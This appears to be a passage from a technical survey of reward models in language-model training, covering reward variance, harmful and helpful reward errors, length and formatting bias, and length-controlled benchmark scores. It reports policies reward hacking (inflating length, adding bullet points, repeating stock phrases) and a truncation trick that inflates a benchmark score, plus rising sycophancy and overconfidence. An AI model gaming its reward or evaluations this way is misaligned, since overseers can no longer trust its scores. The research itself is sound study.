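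A response's logit is the logarithm of its probability before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. Both reward models have an average score of 0.5 here. The first step raises A's logit by 0.007 under Narrow and 0.13 under Wide. After ten steps, A's probability is 36% under Narrow and 77% under Wide. Over those steps, the average true quality rises from 0.50 to 0.52 under Narrow and to 0.81 under Wide, despite Wide's mistake.

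Razin and colleagues call the relevant quantity reward variance. For a prompt $x$ and a policy $\pi$, it is the variance of the reward over responses $y$ that the policy would write:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}\big[R(x,y)\big]$$

In the example, the variance is 0.00027 for Narrow and 0.107 for Wide, which is about 400 times as large. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so if the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. The result holds for true quality as well as for the training reward, however accurate the reward model is.

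Multiplying all of Narrow's scores by 20 would solve the problem in the example. But a reward model can also have low variance because it uses most of its range for responses the policy never writes. For instance, it might score gibberish at −1 and every fluent answer at about 0.9. Rescaling wouldn't help much, because the differences among fluent answers would still be a tiny part of the range. Low variance can also come from harsh grading. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) warns that an evaluator of coding agents can stall learning if it gives every attempt a low score, even when the attempts are flawed.

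Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, using another reward model's scores as the measure of true quality. They put all rewards on the same scale and compared five ordinary reward models with an artificial one, which kept the true ranking but moved the scores closer together. The artificial reward model had perfect accuracy and a variance of 0.11, against 0.31 to 0.63 for the others, and true quality rose much more slowly when Pythia was trained on it. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on one of the ordinary reward models raised true quality more than training directly on the true-quality scores, which had a variance of only 0.26.

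After one epoch, the gain in true quality correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations probably understate the value of accuracy among ordinary reward models, because they come from only six models, one of which was built to have perfect accuracy and low variance. Accuracy also matters more as training continues. With the imperfect reward models, true quality levelled off sooner and could fall. At a given level of true quality, the more accurate reward models usually left the policy closer to its starting point.

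Variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy. When Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama policies with four public reward models, the best reward model differed from policy to policy. The reward model with the highest variance raised the training reward most for every policy, but it was inaccurate and didn't produce the best responses. This dependence on the policy may help explain why Tulu did so badly when Malik and colleagues trained it with the Llama-based reward models, though they didn't measure variance.

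The theory may also explain why accuracy predicts best-of-n results so much better than PPO results. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so with Narrow it would always pick the best response available, however small the difference in score. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n.

### Which errors do harm

Ranking accuracy also counts every error equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) instead classifies errors by how they affect policy gradient training.

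One familiar harmful error is giving a bad response a high reward, which leads to reward hacking. Giving it a middling reward can also do harm if the policy already writes that response often, because training may get stuck on it.

Benign errors in a reward model have almost no effect on training. If a poor response scores below the policy's average, training will usually make it rarer, so its exact score hardly matters. An error on a response that the policy almost never writes is also benign, at least for a limited period of training. In this analysis, Shang and colleagues assume that rewards stay between −1 and 1, which excludes the rare, enormous errors that Kwa and colleagues found can be disastrous.

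An error in the reward model can even help training. Suppose the best response deserves a reward of 1, a decent one deserves 0.8, and all others deserve −1. The policy writes the decent response 30% of the time and the best one only 1% of the time, so its average reward is −0.44. With correct rewards, the update rule raises the decent response's logit by 0.3 × 1.24 = 0.37 and the best response's by 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014. The decent response's logit grows 26 times as fast, and soon the policy writes almost nothing else. Its average reward is then close to 0.8. Progress almost stops, because the best response's reward is only 0.2 above that average and the policy hardly ever writes it. If the reward model wrongly gave the decent response −1, only the best response would be above average, and training would move the policy directly towards it.

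Shang and colleagues prove that such an error can save an arbitrarily large amount of time if the best response is rare enough at the start. Their proof treats the responses as unrelated. When the decent and best responses are very similar, penalising the decent one can also make the best one less likely, and the same error can stop the policy from ever settling on the best response.

A similar effect appeared in a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, when it was trained on prompts that each had two constraints. If the model already met one constraint much more often than the other, giving half credit for each could lead it to learn only the easier one, while giving credit only for meeting both could lead it to learn both. The opposite happened in some cases, so strict rewards aren't always better.

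Shang and colleagues propose a harm-aware accuracy for reward models. It doesn't count a ranking error if all the worse responses in the comparison score below the policy's average reward, because training is unlikely to reinforce them. They trained four language models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, using 13 reward models each. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in true quality better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The predictions were much worse when accuracy was measured on RewardBench 2 instead of on the training prompts. Accuracy is therefore a poor basis for choosing among reward models, even when harmless errors are excluded.

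### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A reward model can also rank a pair correctly because of a feature that has little to do with quality. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, studied this in generative reward models, which write out the reasons for their verdicts. In one example, a user describes freezing during a presentation. The reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic reply to the clinical one, but the reason it gives is that the reply uses bullet points. A chat model trained with such a reward model could earn rewards by adding bullet points to unsympathetic replies.

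Two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, differed in accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points on each of three benchmarks. Each judge supplied the reward for training a Qwen3-8B policy, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy's average score on outside tests kept improving with Qwen3-14B as the judge but collapsed with RRM-32B.

Lai and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to compare the judges' reasons with reference explanations. On one benchmark, HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 40% of Qwen3-14B's had reasons that failed this check. They then trained new judges, rewarding some for a correct verdict alone and others for a correct verdict with a sound reason. The two 8-billion-parameter judges had almost the same accuracy on all three benchmarks. On Arena-Hard 2.0, however, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge scored 53.1 and the policy trained with the other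 judge scored 59.5, both up from 26.5.

Across their experiments, a judge's accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the average result of the policy it trained, depending on the benchmark. For the share of verdicts that were both correct and soundly reasoned, the correlation with those results was 0.92 to 0.96. The measure is promising, but the evidence comes from a handful of policies that all started from the same model. Gemini 3 Pro also both wrote the reference explanations and checked the judges against them, so the measure partly reflects how closely a judge's reasoning resembles Gemini's.

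### Judges that reason and judges that only answer

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, compared two kinds of judge on short stories and found that the more accurate kind often trained the worse policy. Thinking judges write out their reasoning before choosing between two stories, while Answer-Only judges give only a verdict.

Raychev and colleagues used Qwen3 models throughout. They first trained a 32-billion-parameter gold evaluator on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as the better one. It agreed with the votes on 79% of pairs it hadn't seen. They used its choices to train smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and then used each judge to train policies with online DPO, in which the policy writes two new stories for each prompt, the judge picks one, and the update makes that story more likely relative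 to the other. Every ten steps, the gold evaluator compared the policy's stories with those of other checkpoints. These comparisons gave each checkpoint an Elo rating, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

The Thinking judges agreed with the gold evaluator more often than the Answer-Only judges did at every size. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the Answer-Only judge reached a higher peak rating. Its average lead across all eight was 126 points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. The 95% interval for the lead was above zero in five settings. These intervals cover only the uncertainty from the sample of comparisons. Each policy had only one training run, so some of the differences could be luck.

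The Answer-Only judges also learned by imitating the correct verdicts, while the Thinking judges learned through GRPO, so the reversal can't be attributed to reasoning alone. A separate experiment avoids this problem by comparing checkpoints of a single Thinking judge. Its accuracy rose from 59.7% before training to 79.2% at step 250 and 82.3% at step 300, but the step-250 checkpoint trained a better policy than the step-300 checkpoint.

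One possible explanation is that the Thinking judges, which GRPO rewarded only for their verdicts, learned reasoning that worked on human stories but failed on the policy's. This would fit Lai's results, but Raychev and colleagues didn't test it. They did observe over-optimisation like that measured by Gao and colleagues. In one run, the Thinking judge's rating of the policy rose by 163 points between steps 320 and 460, while the policy's gold rating fell by 301. On average, policies trained with Thinking judges lost 130 points between their peak and the end of training, compared with 60 for those trained with Answer-Only judges.

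A higher gold rating didn't guarantee better or more varied stories. When the policy and judge both had 4 billion parameters, the Answer-Only policy's rating peaked 135 points higher than the Thinking policy's, but 94% of its stories at that peak began with the same line. The gold evaluator is itself an Answer-Only model, so it may share preferences with the judges that did best.

Raychev and colleagues therefore had a different judge, a much larger Qwen3 model, compare the policies at their peaks on 40 prompts in each of two settings. The Answer-Only policies won 42 of the 80 comparisons, or 52.5% (95% interval 41.7% to 63.1%). They won 17 of 40 with 4-billion-parameter training judges and 25 of 40 with 14-billion-parameter ones. The gold ratings imply win rates of about 69% and 82% in those settings, so much of the advantage may be specific to the gold evaluator. The reversal is good evidence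 that accuracy on fixed pairs can be a poor predictor of training results under a given evaluator, but it is not good evidence that training with Answer-Only judges produces stories people would prefer.

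## Response length: how it inflates rewards and how benchmarks correct for it

Response length is the best-studied feature that can earn reward without improving an answer. LLM judges tend to favour longer responses too, so a policy that learns to write more can raise both its training reward and its benchmark score. AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena now offer length-corrected scores, and a policy can appear better on the raw score but not on the corrected one.

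### How much of the reward gain was length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the reward gain from ordinary PPO training came from longer responses. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three public preference datasets. WebGPT has about 20,000 human comparisons between long answers to general questions. Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers from the technical forum Stack Exchange, where the answer with more upvotes counts as better. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of conversational replies, which a language model wrote under prompts designed to make one reply more helpful than the other. Training increased the average response length on all three, from 100 tokens to 230 on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

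The average reward can rise during training because the policy writes better responses of a given length, or because it shifts to lengths that the reward model scores higher. To separate these effects, Singhal and colleagues sorted responses into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after training within each bucket. In a hypothetical example, 100-token responses start with an average reward of 0.2 and 200-token responses with 1.0. Training raises both averages by 0.1 and the share of 200-token responses from 10% to 90%. The overall average rises by 0.74, from 0.28 to 1.02, but only 0.10 of that gain (14%) is improvement at equal length.

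| Dataset | Total reward gain | Gain at equal length | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| RLCD | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |
| Stack | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |

The WebGPT figure is imprecise because response lengths before and after training overlapped little. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the average WebGPT response to 120 tokens. The equal-length share was then 15% on WebGPT, 19% on RLCD and 57% on Stack. They suggest that Stack's share was higher partly because its responses were already near the maximum length, so the policy could gain little by writing more.

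They then replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at length:

$$R = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}}{L} - 1\right|$$

The target length $L$ was 156 tokens on WebGPT, 120 on RLCD and 250 on Stack. A response of exactly the target length earned a reward of 1, and one of half that length earned 0.5. Simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models, compared the trained policies' responses with the starting model's. The policies trained on length alone won 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 64% on RLCD and 59% on Stack, compared with 58%, 63% and 58% for those trained with learned reward models.

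Any preference the simulated annotators have for long responses doesn't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the length-trained policy wrote 118 tokens on average. Picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model gave an average of 141 tokens but a win rate of only 48%. Removing the KL penalty from the length-only training raised the average to 167 tokens and lowered the win rate to 53%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty discouraged repetition and other easy ways to fill space, so the policy had to add description instead. Training for length may therefore have improved the responses somewhat. The learned reward models did no better by this measure, which is more worrying.

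The preference data only partly explains the bias towards longer responses. Always choosing the longer response would match 56% of the labels on WebGPT, 60% on Stack and 63% on RLCD. But among responses to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. The reward models learned little from most comparisons, and their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favoured the longer response.

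Singhal and colleagues balanced the preference data so that longer responses won no more often than shorter ones. On WebGPT this removed the correlation between length and reward but left the reward model barely more accurate than chance, and on RLCD the correlation hardly changed. It worked well on Stack, where the policy trained with the balanced reward model wrote only 148 tokens on average and the simulated annotators preferred its responses to the ordinary PPO policy's 57% of the time.

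These reward models were weak by current standards (the one for WebGPT ranked only 61.5% of pairs correctly), so the 2% share is best read as an extreme case from 2023. Training can still make responses longer. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that standard GRPO doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's responses on Arena-Hard, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. When the rewards were rescaled to discourage needless length, the average stayed at 1,178 tokens and the Arena-Hard score rose from 77.2 to 92.8. Extra length can't explain that gain, because the average barely changed, but the judge could still be responding to some other feature of style.

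### Correcting the reward

The simplest remedy is to subtract a fixed penalty for every character or token. But reward models use different scales, so a penalty that barely affects one model's scores can dominate another's.

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates the average reward at each length and subtracts it from each response's reward. For example, responses of about 1,000 characters might earn 2.0 on average and those of about 2,000 might earn 3.0. A long response that scores 3.2 is 0.2 above the average for its length, while a short one that scores 2.5 is 0.5 above, so the correction ranks the short one higher. Across 33 reward models, the correction raised scores on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, by an average of 3.1 points.

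Huang and colleagues also tested the corrected rewards in training. They took five responses to each of about 60,000 prompts, used the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as a preference pair, and trained two models on the pairs with DPO. With one of the two reward models they tried, the results on AlpacaEval 2 were:

| Reward used to choose pairs | Llama 3 8B: controlled win rate | Llama 3 8B: characters | Gemma 2 9B: controlled win rate | Gemma 2 9B: characters |
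|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 23.9% | 1,967 | 47.0% | 1,521 |
| Original reward | 41.8% | 2,404 | 62.8% | 2,365 |
| Fixed charge per character | 50.0% | 1,989 | 67.5% | 1,491 |
| Average for length subtracted | 51.4% | 1,867 | 69.5% | 1,798 |

Training on the original reward improved the models even after AlpacaEval corrected for length, so the gain didn't come only from longer responses. Both corrected rewards did better, and the fixed penalty for length achieved most of the extra improvement. If longer responses really are better on some prompts, both corrections remove that information along with the bias. Huang and colleagues assume that true quality is unrelated to length, but offer a setting that subtracts only part of the estimated bias for cases where the two are related.

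More recent reward models may have the opposite bias and prefer shorter responses. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using concise and verbose versions of the solutions. Four were worse at recognising the correct answer when it was verbose. One model from AllenAI, for example, chose correctly 81% of the time when the correct answer was concise and 56% when it was verbose. A correction for length raised the second figure to 76%, whereas a length penalty would presumably have lowered it. The fifth model, an older type called DeBERTa, scored 84% when the correct answer was verbose and 50% when it was concise. After the correction, these scores fell to 47% and 46%, so the model seems to have relied on length alone in this test.

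A successful correction for length can also push the policy towards another feature, such as higher stated confidence. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens, with four runs per setting. The largest penalty cut the average response from 204 tokens to 170. But accuracy on TriviaQA, which has open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%, and the policy's stated confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU did not change. Training without a penalty did not change confidence or TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty was responsible.

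Lamparth and colleagues explain that a length penalty discourages hedging, which takes extra words, and that reward models already tend to favour confident answers. Length may also be related to sycophancy. They examined 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a conflict. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. However, the length penalty had no significant effect on sycophancy in the training runs.

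They also retested Huang's correction by using it to select responses in best-of-n sampling. Across the pooled AlpacaEval responses, the correction cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But among responses to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models all favoured shorter ones after correction, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before. Selecting responses with corrected rewards lowered the length-controlled win rate in two settings and raised it in two others.

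Pooling different prompts can produce this result. Suppose requests for essays get long responses with high rewards and requests for a single fact get short responses with low rewards, but length makes no difference to the reward within either group. Across the two groups, longer responses get higher rewards, so the correction subtracts more from them. The corrected reward then wrongly favours the shorter of two essays on the same subject. Training and best-of-n both compare responses to the same prompt, so the relevant correlation is the one between length and reward within each prompt, not across pooled prompts.

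### The length-controlled win rate

AlpacaEval's correction works on the judge's verdicts instead of the reward. To estimate the win rate at equal length, Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression, which predicts a probability from a sum of terms. For tested model $m$, baseline $b$ and instruction $x$, the predicted probability that the judge prefers the tested model is

$$\sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} \;+\; \underbrace{\phi_m \tanh\!\Big(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\Big)}_{\text{length}} \;+\; \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

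where $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. The three terms work as follows:

- The model term is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline. It is the same for every instruction.
- The length term starts with the difference between the two responses' lengths, $\ell_m - \ell_b$, and divides it by $s$, the standard deviation of such differences. The function tanh then squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1, because a response that is already far longer gains little from still more words. The coefficient $\phi_m$ measures how much length affects the verdicts on this particular model.
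- The instruction term allows for the fact that some requests are harder for the baseline than others. The difficulty of instruction $x$ is $\gamma_x$, and the $\psi$ coefficients measure how strongly each model's results depend on it. This makes the estimates more precise.

After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length difference to zero. Since tanh(0) is 0, the length term disappears, and the controlled win rate is the average of what remains:

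$$100 \times \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)\big]$$

As a simple example without the instruction term, suppose the model term is −0.2, the length coefficient is 0.6, and the tested model's response is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The tanh of 1 is 0.76, so the length term is 0.6 × 0.76 = 0.46. The two terms sum to 0.26, which the logistic function converts to a raw win probability of 56%. Removing the length term leaves −0.2, which gives a probability of 45%. The model is therefore slightly worse than the baseline at equal length, even though its raw win probability is above 50%. If its response were three standard deviations longer, the raw probability would still be only 60%, because tanh levels off.

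The difficulty of each instruction comes from a joint fit to all the models on the leaderboard. The other coefficients are fitted separately for each model, so adding a new model doesn't change older scores. Like an ordinary win rate, the controlled score is 50% when a model is compared with itself, and swapping the tested model and the baseline turns 45% into 55%.

Because each model has its own length coefficient, the regression estimates the effect of length by checking whether the judge prefers the model more often on instructions where its responses are relatively long. This can fail for a policy that has learned to write far more on every instruction. Suppose its responses are longer than the baseline's by 1,200 characters on average, with a standard deviation of 300. Most of the normalised differences lie between 3 and 5, and their tanh values are all above 0.99. The length feature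 is almost constant, so the regression can't separate its effect from the model's general advantage, and the controlled win rate may still include much of the benefit of verbosity. Reporting the average length next to the win rate makes such cases easy to spot.

### Testing the correction

Dubois and colleagues asked models to answer either as concisely or in as much detail as possible, and compared the win rates. A good length correction should narrow the gap between them.

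| Model and score | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, raw | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, controlled | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1, raw | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| Claude 2.1, controlled | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

Controlling for length shrinks the range of GPT-4 Turbo's scores across the three prompts from 41 percentage points to 10. Claude 2.1's range shrinks only from 15 points to 12, so a developer could still have raised its controlled score by asking for more detail. Averaged over the models tested, the relative spread between the prompts falls from 25% to 10%.

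Correcting for length raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, where people vote, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. With so few models, the improvement could still be chance (p = 0.07), but it suggests that the correction brought the ranking closer to people's preferences rather than simply favouring short answers.

On the March 2024 AlpacaEval leaderboard, correcting for length removed one open Mistral model's lead over the June 2023 version of GPT-4. The Mistral model had been trained with DPO and then used a reward model to pick the best of 16 responses. Its responses averaged 2,616 characters and its raw win rate was 34.9%, compared with 1,140 characters and 15.8% for GPT-4. After the correction, the win rates were 30.0% for the Mistral model and 30.2% for GPT-4. In general, the models that lost the most places were open ones trained with RLHF. Dubois and colleagues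 say this fits the idea that these models had been exploiting AlpacaEval's preference for length.

Correcting for length can give developers a new way to inflate their scores. Suppose a developer keeps the 50 responses that compare best with the baseline's and cuts the other 755 to a few characters. If the model wins half of the 50 and loses with all 755 shortened responses, its raw win rate is about 3%. But the regression attributes those 755 losses to length, so it predicts that the model would win about half the time at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues truncated GPT-4's responses in this way, the raw win rate was 3.7% and the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%.

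They guard against this with regularisation, which penalises a large length coefficient in the regression. The regression therefore attributes poor results to the model first and uses length only to explain what remains. This cut the manipulated score to 12.2% and had almost no effect on ordinary models. But 12.2% was still three times the raw win rate, so the protection is only partial. A policy that gives brief replies to questions it can't answer could also produce a similar pattern without any manipulation.

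Dubois and colleagues also considered simpler corrections. One calculates the average win rate separately for instructions where the model's response is longer than the baseline's and for those where it is shorter, then averages the two. Its scores correlated less well with Chatbot Arena, at 0.95, and truncating responses raised the score by 41 points, because a handful of good responses could make up half the total.

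### When the extra words are useful

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that judges mainly reward information, which longer responses usually contain more of. They divide the quality of a response into desirability, such as correctness and consistency, and information mass, which they measure with conditional entropy. When they pasted each of GPT-4 Turbo's responses three times in a row, the win rate against the originals fell below 50%. Asking for more detail raised the win rate. A correction that treats all length as bias can therefore penalise a policy for learning to include information the user needed.

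Hu and colleagues then asked people to compare the same pairs of responses. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the tested responses under three different prompts, one of which asked for detail, relevance and logic together. In half of the comparisons, the baseline was AlpacaEval's usual set of GPT-4 Turbo responses. In the other half, which they call AdapAlpaca, it was a GPT-4 Turbo response of similar length to the tested one, taken from five sets they had generated, ranging from 0–200 words to 800–1,000.

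| Prompt | People, usual baseline | Raw win rate | Controlled win rate | People, similar length | Judge, similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

Hu and colleagues point out that the raw win rate is closer than the length-controlled one to people's choices against the usual baseline. But those people were judging responses of different lengths, and the controlled win rate is meant to estimate the result at equal lengths, so it is somewhat fairer to compare it with people's choices between responses of similar length. It differed from those choices by about 2 points for the detailed prompt, 6 for the concise one and 10 for the combined one. A developer relying on the controlled win rate would have concluded that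 the combined prompt had achieved nothing, although people preferred its responses 59% of the time.

The matched baselines can also show how much of a training gain depends on length. Hu and colleagues compared TÜLU 2 models before and after DPO, which made the models' responses 39% to 45% longer.

| Size | Gain on AlpacaEval | Gain with similar lengths |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 4.7 points | 3.2 points |
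| 13 billion | 6.5 points | 5.1 points |
| 70 billion | 8.3 points | 7.0 points |

Between 68% and 84% of the gain remains when the lengths are similar. However, all the models have higher win rates against the matched baselines, and a percentage point is easier to gain from a win rate of 10% than from 4%. Measured in Bradley–Terry scores, which allow for this, 53% to 67% of the gain remains. So length inflated the improvement considerably but didn't account for all of it. Matching has a drawback, because a response written to a set length may be worse than one of natural length. The judge is also still GPT-4 Turbo.

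AlpacaEval also has an old baseline, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, which current models should beat on most instructions. If training raises the model term by 0.5, a policy that starts at a 50% win rate rises to 62%, but one that starts at 95% rises only to 97%, which is easy to mistake for no change. The baseline also sets the length at which models are compared, about 2,000 characters, which may not suit what people now ask for. Dubois and colleagues' regression can predict the win rate against any other model on the leaderboard, so switching to a stronger baseline wouldn't require new judgements, but it would still rely on the old judge's verdicts.

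### Controlling for formatting as well

Length control doesn't correct for headings, bold text or lists, which a reward model may also favour. Huang and colleagues' correction raised RewardBench scores by an average of 1.9 points when applied to this Markdown formatting, compared with 3.1 points when applied to length.

Chatbot Arena's organisers, then called LMSYS, introduced a broader correction in August 2024. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how they added four features to the Bradley–Terry regression that ranks the models: the number of tokens, headings, bold elements and lists. Each enters as a relative difference between responses A and B:

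$$\frac{\text{feature}_A - \text{feature}_B}{\text{feature}_A + \text{feature}_B}$$

Comparing a 520-token response with a 500-token one gives 0.02, while comparing a 40-token response with a 20-token one gives 0.33, although both pairs differ by 20 tokens. After a further normalisation, the regression estimates one coefficient for each feature and a strength for each model. The published ranking uses only the strengths.

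In LMSYS's regression, length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. One unit of the length feature would give a model 56% of the votes against an equally strong opponent, and one unit of the list feature would give it 51%. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Much of the apparent appeal of lists therefore came from their tendency to appear in longer responses.

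After the correction, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. For Claude 3 Opus, formatting affected its rank more than length did, since controlling for formatting alone moved it to 8th and controlling for length alone moved it only to 14th.

Unlike AlpacaEval, this method uses the same length coefficient for every model. It can therefore correct the score of a model that always writes at length, because it can estimate the effect of length from votes on other models. But it deducts the same amount from every model's score for an extra paragraph, whether or not the paragraph is useful. LMSYS warns that the analysis is observational. For instance, a model that works through problems step by step may give answers that are longer and more often correct, and the regression could attribute some of that improvement to length.

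Arena-Hard 2.0's official configuration applies style control to an LLM judge's verdicts rather than to people's votes. Scores with style control aren't comparable with raw scores, so the Arena-Hard version and settings matter as much as the judge.

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, still publishes a text ranking with style control. After andreferretti pointed out in *Text style control is out of sync* that a model released in 2026 was missing, a staff member updated the public data by hand. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added controls for the number of emojis and for five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive. Controlling for sentiment raises the same difficulty as controlling for length, because positive responses may also tend to be better ones, as Arena notes.

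According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), style affects votes differently for models that search the web, so their leaderboard has used the ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking by default since August 2025. In May 2026, Arena began to count votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. In these votes, people favoured the response on the left and models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier replies, so Arena added a regression term for each bias. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, also ranks models from human votes, and its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) lists response length, Markdown formatting and loading time among the factors it controls for.

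Regression can remove only the effects of measured features. The features named here do not include expressed confidence, which rose when Lamparth and colleagues penalised their policy for length.

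## Training runs in which an outside benchmark was checked

Five studies from 2025 and 2026 trained chat models with reinforcement learning and tested them on outside benchmarks at several points. The benchmark scores rose early in training, sometimes by a lot, but in most runs they later fell while the training reward kept rising. Gao and colleagues had measured the same pattern with gold reward models. The timing and size of the fall differed between studies, and four of them tested whether changing the reward helped.

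Only one of the benchmarks, AlpacaEval, tests general chat. The others each test open-ended answers in a single field: MindEval (mental-health support), EQ-Bench Creative Writing (short stories), HealthBench (medical questions), ResearchQA (scholarly questions) and PRBench-Finance (finance). A lower score on one of these doesn't necessarily mean the model has become worse at ordinary conversation.

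### A gain on AlpacaEval that didn't last

For general chat, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared GRPO with their own variant, divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open chat model, with an 8-billion-parameter preference model called Skywork-Reward. According to the appendix, the prompts came from UltraFeedback, but the main text lists HH-RLHF for its Qwen3 run.

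GRPO and DPPO both limit how far a single update can move the policy, but they measure the movement differently. GRPO uses the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, and stops moving the probability further once the ratio leaves a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. If a rare token's probability rises from 0.01% to 1%, the ratio is 100 and GRPO cuts the change off, even though the probability has moved by less than one percentage point. Yet GRPO allows a common token's probability to fall from 99% to 80%, a drop of 19 percentage points, because the ratio is 0.81. DPPO limits the change in probability itself. With a limit of 15 percentage points, which Qi and colleagues used in other experiments, it would allow the first change and stop the second.

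DPPO raised the reward much faster than GRPO. The AlpacaEval columns below are for step 150.

| Model | Reward at step 150 | Reward at step 450 | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 59.4% | 69.4% | 3,147 |
| GRPO | 36.7 | 45.2 | 77.1% | 72.2% | 1,756 |
| DPPO | 51.3 | 70.3 | 80.9% | 79.9% | 2,003 |

Training with DPPO made the model's responses more than a third shorter, so extra length can't explain its gain. Before training, its responses were about 50% longer than the baseline's, which put its raw win rate 10 points above its length-controlled one. After training, its responses were about as long as the baseline's and the two rates were nearly equal. Qi and colleagues give no unit for length, but AlpacaEval reports it in characters.

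The GRPO policy gained 18 points on the controlled rate but only 3 on the raw rate, which is based on the responses as written. The other 15 points come from the regression's adjustment for the policy's shorter responses. For DPPO, the raw gain of 10.6 points is the more cautious estimate because it doesn't depend on the regression.

Between steps 150 and 450, the DPPO policy's reward rose from 51.3 to 70.3. Qi and colleagues say that later checkpoints scored lower on AlpacaEval, which they call reward hacking, but they don't give those scores, so the size of the drop is unknown. They reported step 150 because of this drop. Since they used AlpacaEval both to choose the checkpoint and to grade it, the reported gain is somewhat inflated. They also describe 80.9% as the best result on AlpacaEval's community leaderboard, but it is hard to accept that rank as a measure of general ability because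 the model has only 4 billion parameters.

### Habits that spread through a policy

Baldo and colleagues recorded a decline in more detail and examined what the model wrote. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a larger open model, for 200 steps on each of two tasks: writing a counsellor's next reply to a patient, and writing a short story. The counselling reward model had learned from about 30,000 comparisons based on clinical psychologists' annotations, and the story reward model from people's choices between stories.

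On MindEval, a judge rates simulated ten-turn conversations from 1 to 6. The policy trained on the reward model alone peaked at 3.69 and finished at 3.37. On EQ-Bench Creative Writing, which scores stories out of 100, its score peaked at 58.9 and finished at 54.8. The reward model's scores climbed steadily in both runs.

About half of the MindEval decline came from one of its five criteria, which covers whether replies sound natural and avoid repeated phrases and formulaic structure. The score on that criterion fell from 3.29 at the best checkpoint to an average of 2.52 over the last 50 steps. The other four scores each fell by 0.12 to 0.25.

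Over the course of training, the share of the policy's counselling replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. By the end, almost all of its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Similar habits appeared in the policy's private reasoning, which the reward model never scored. The share of reasoning traces that named r/WritingPrompts, the Reddit forum the story prompts came from, grew from 1% to 59%.

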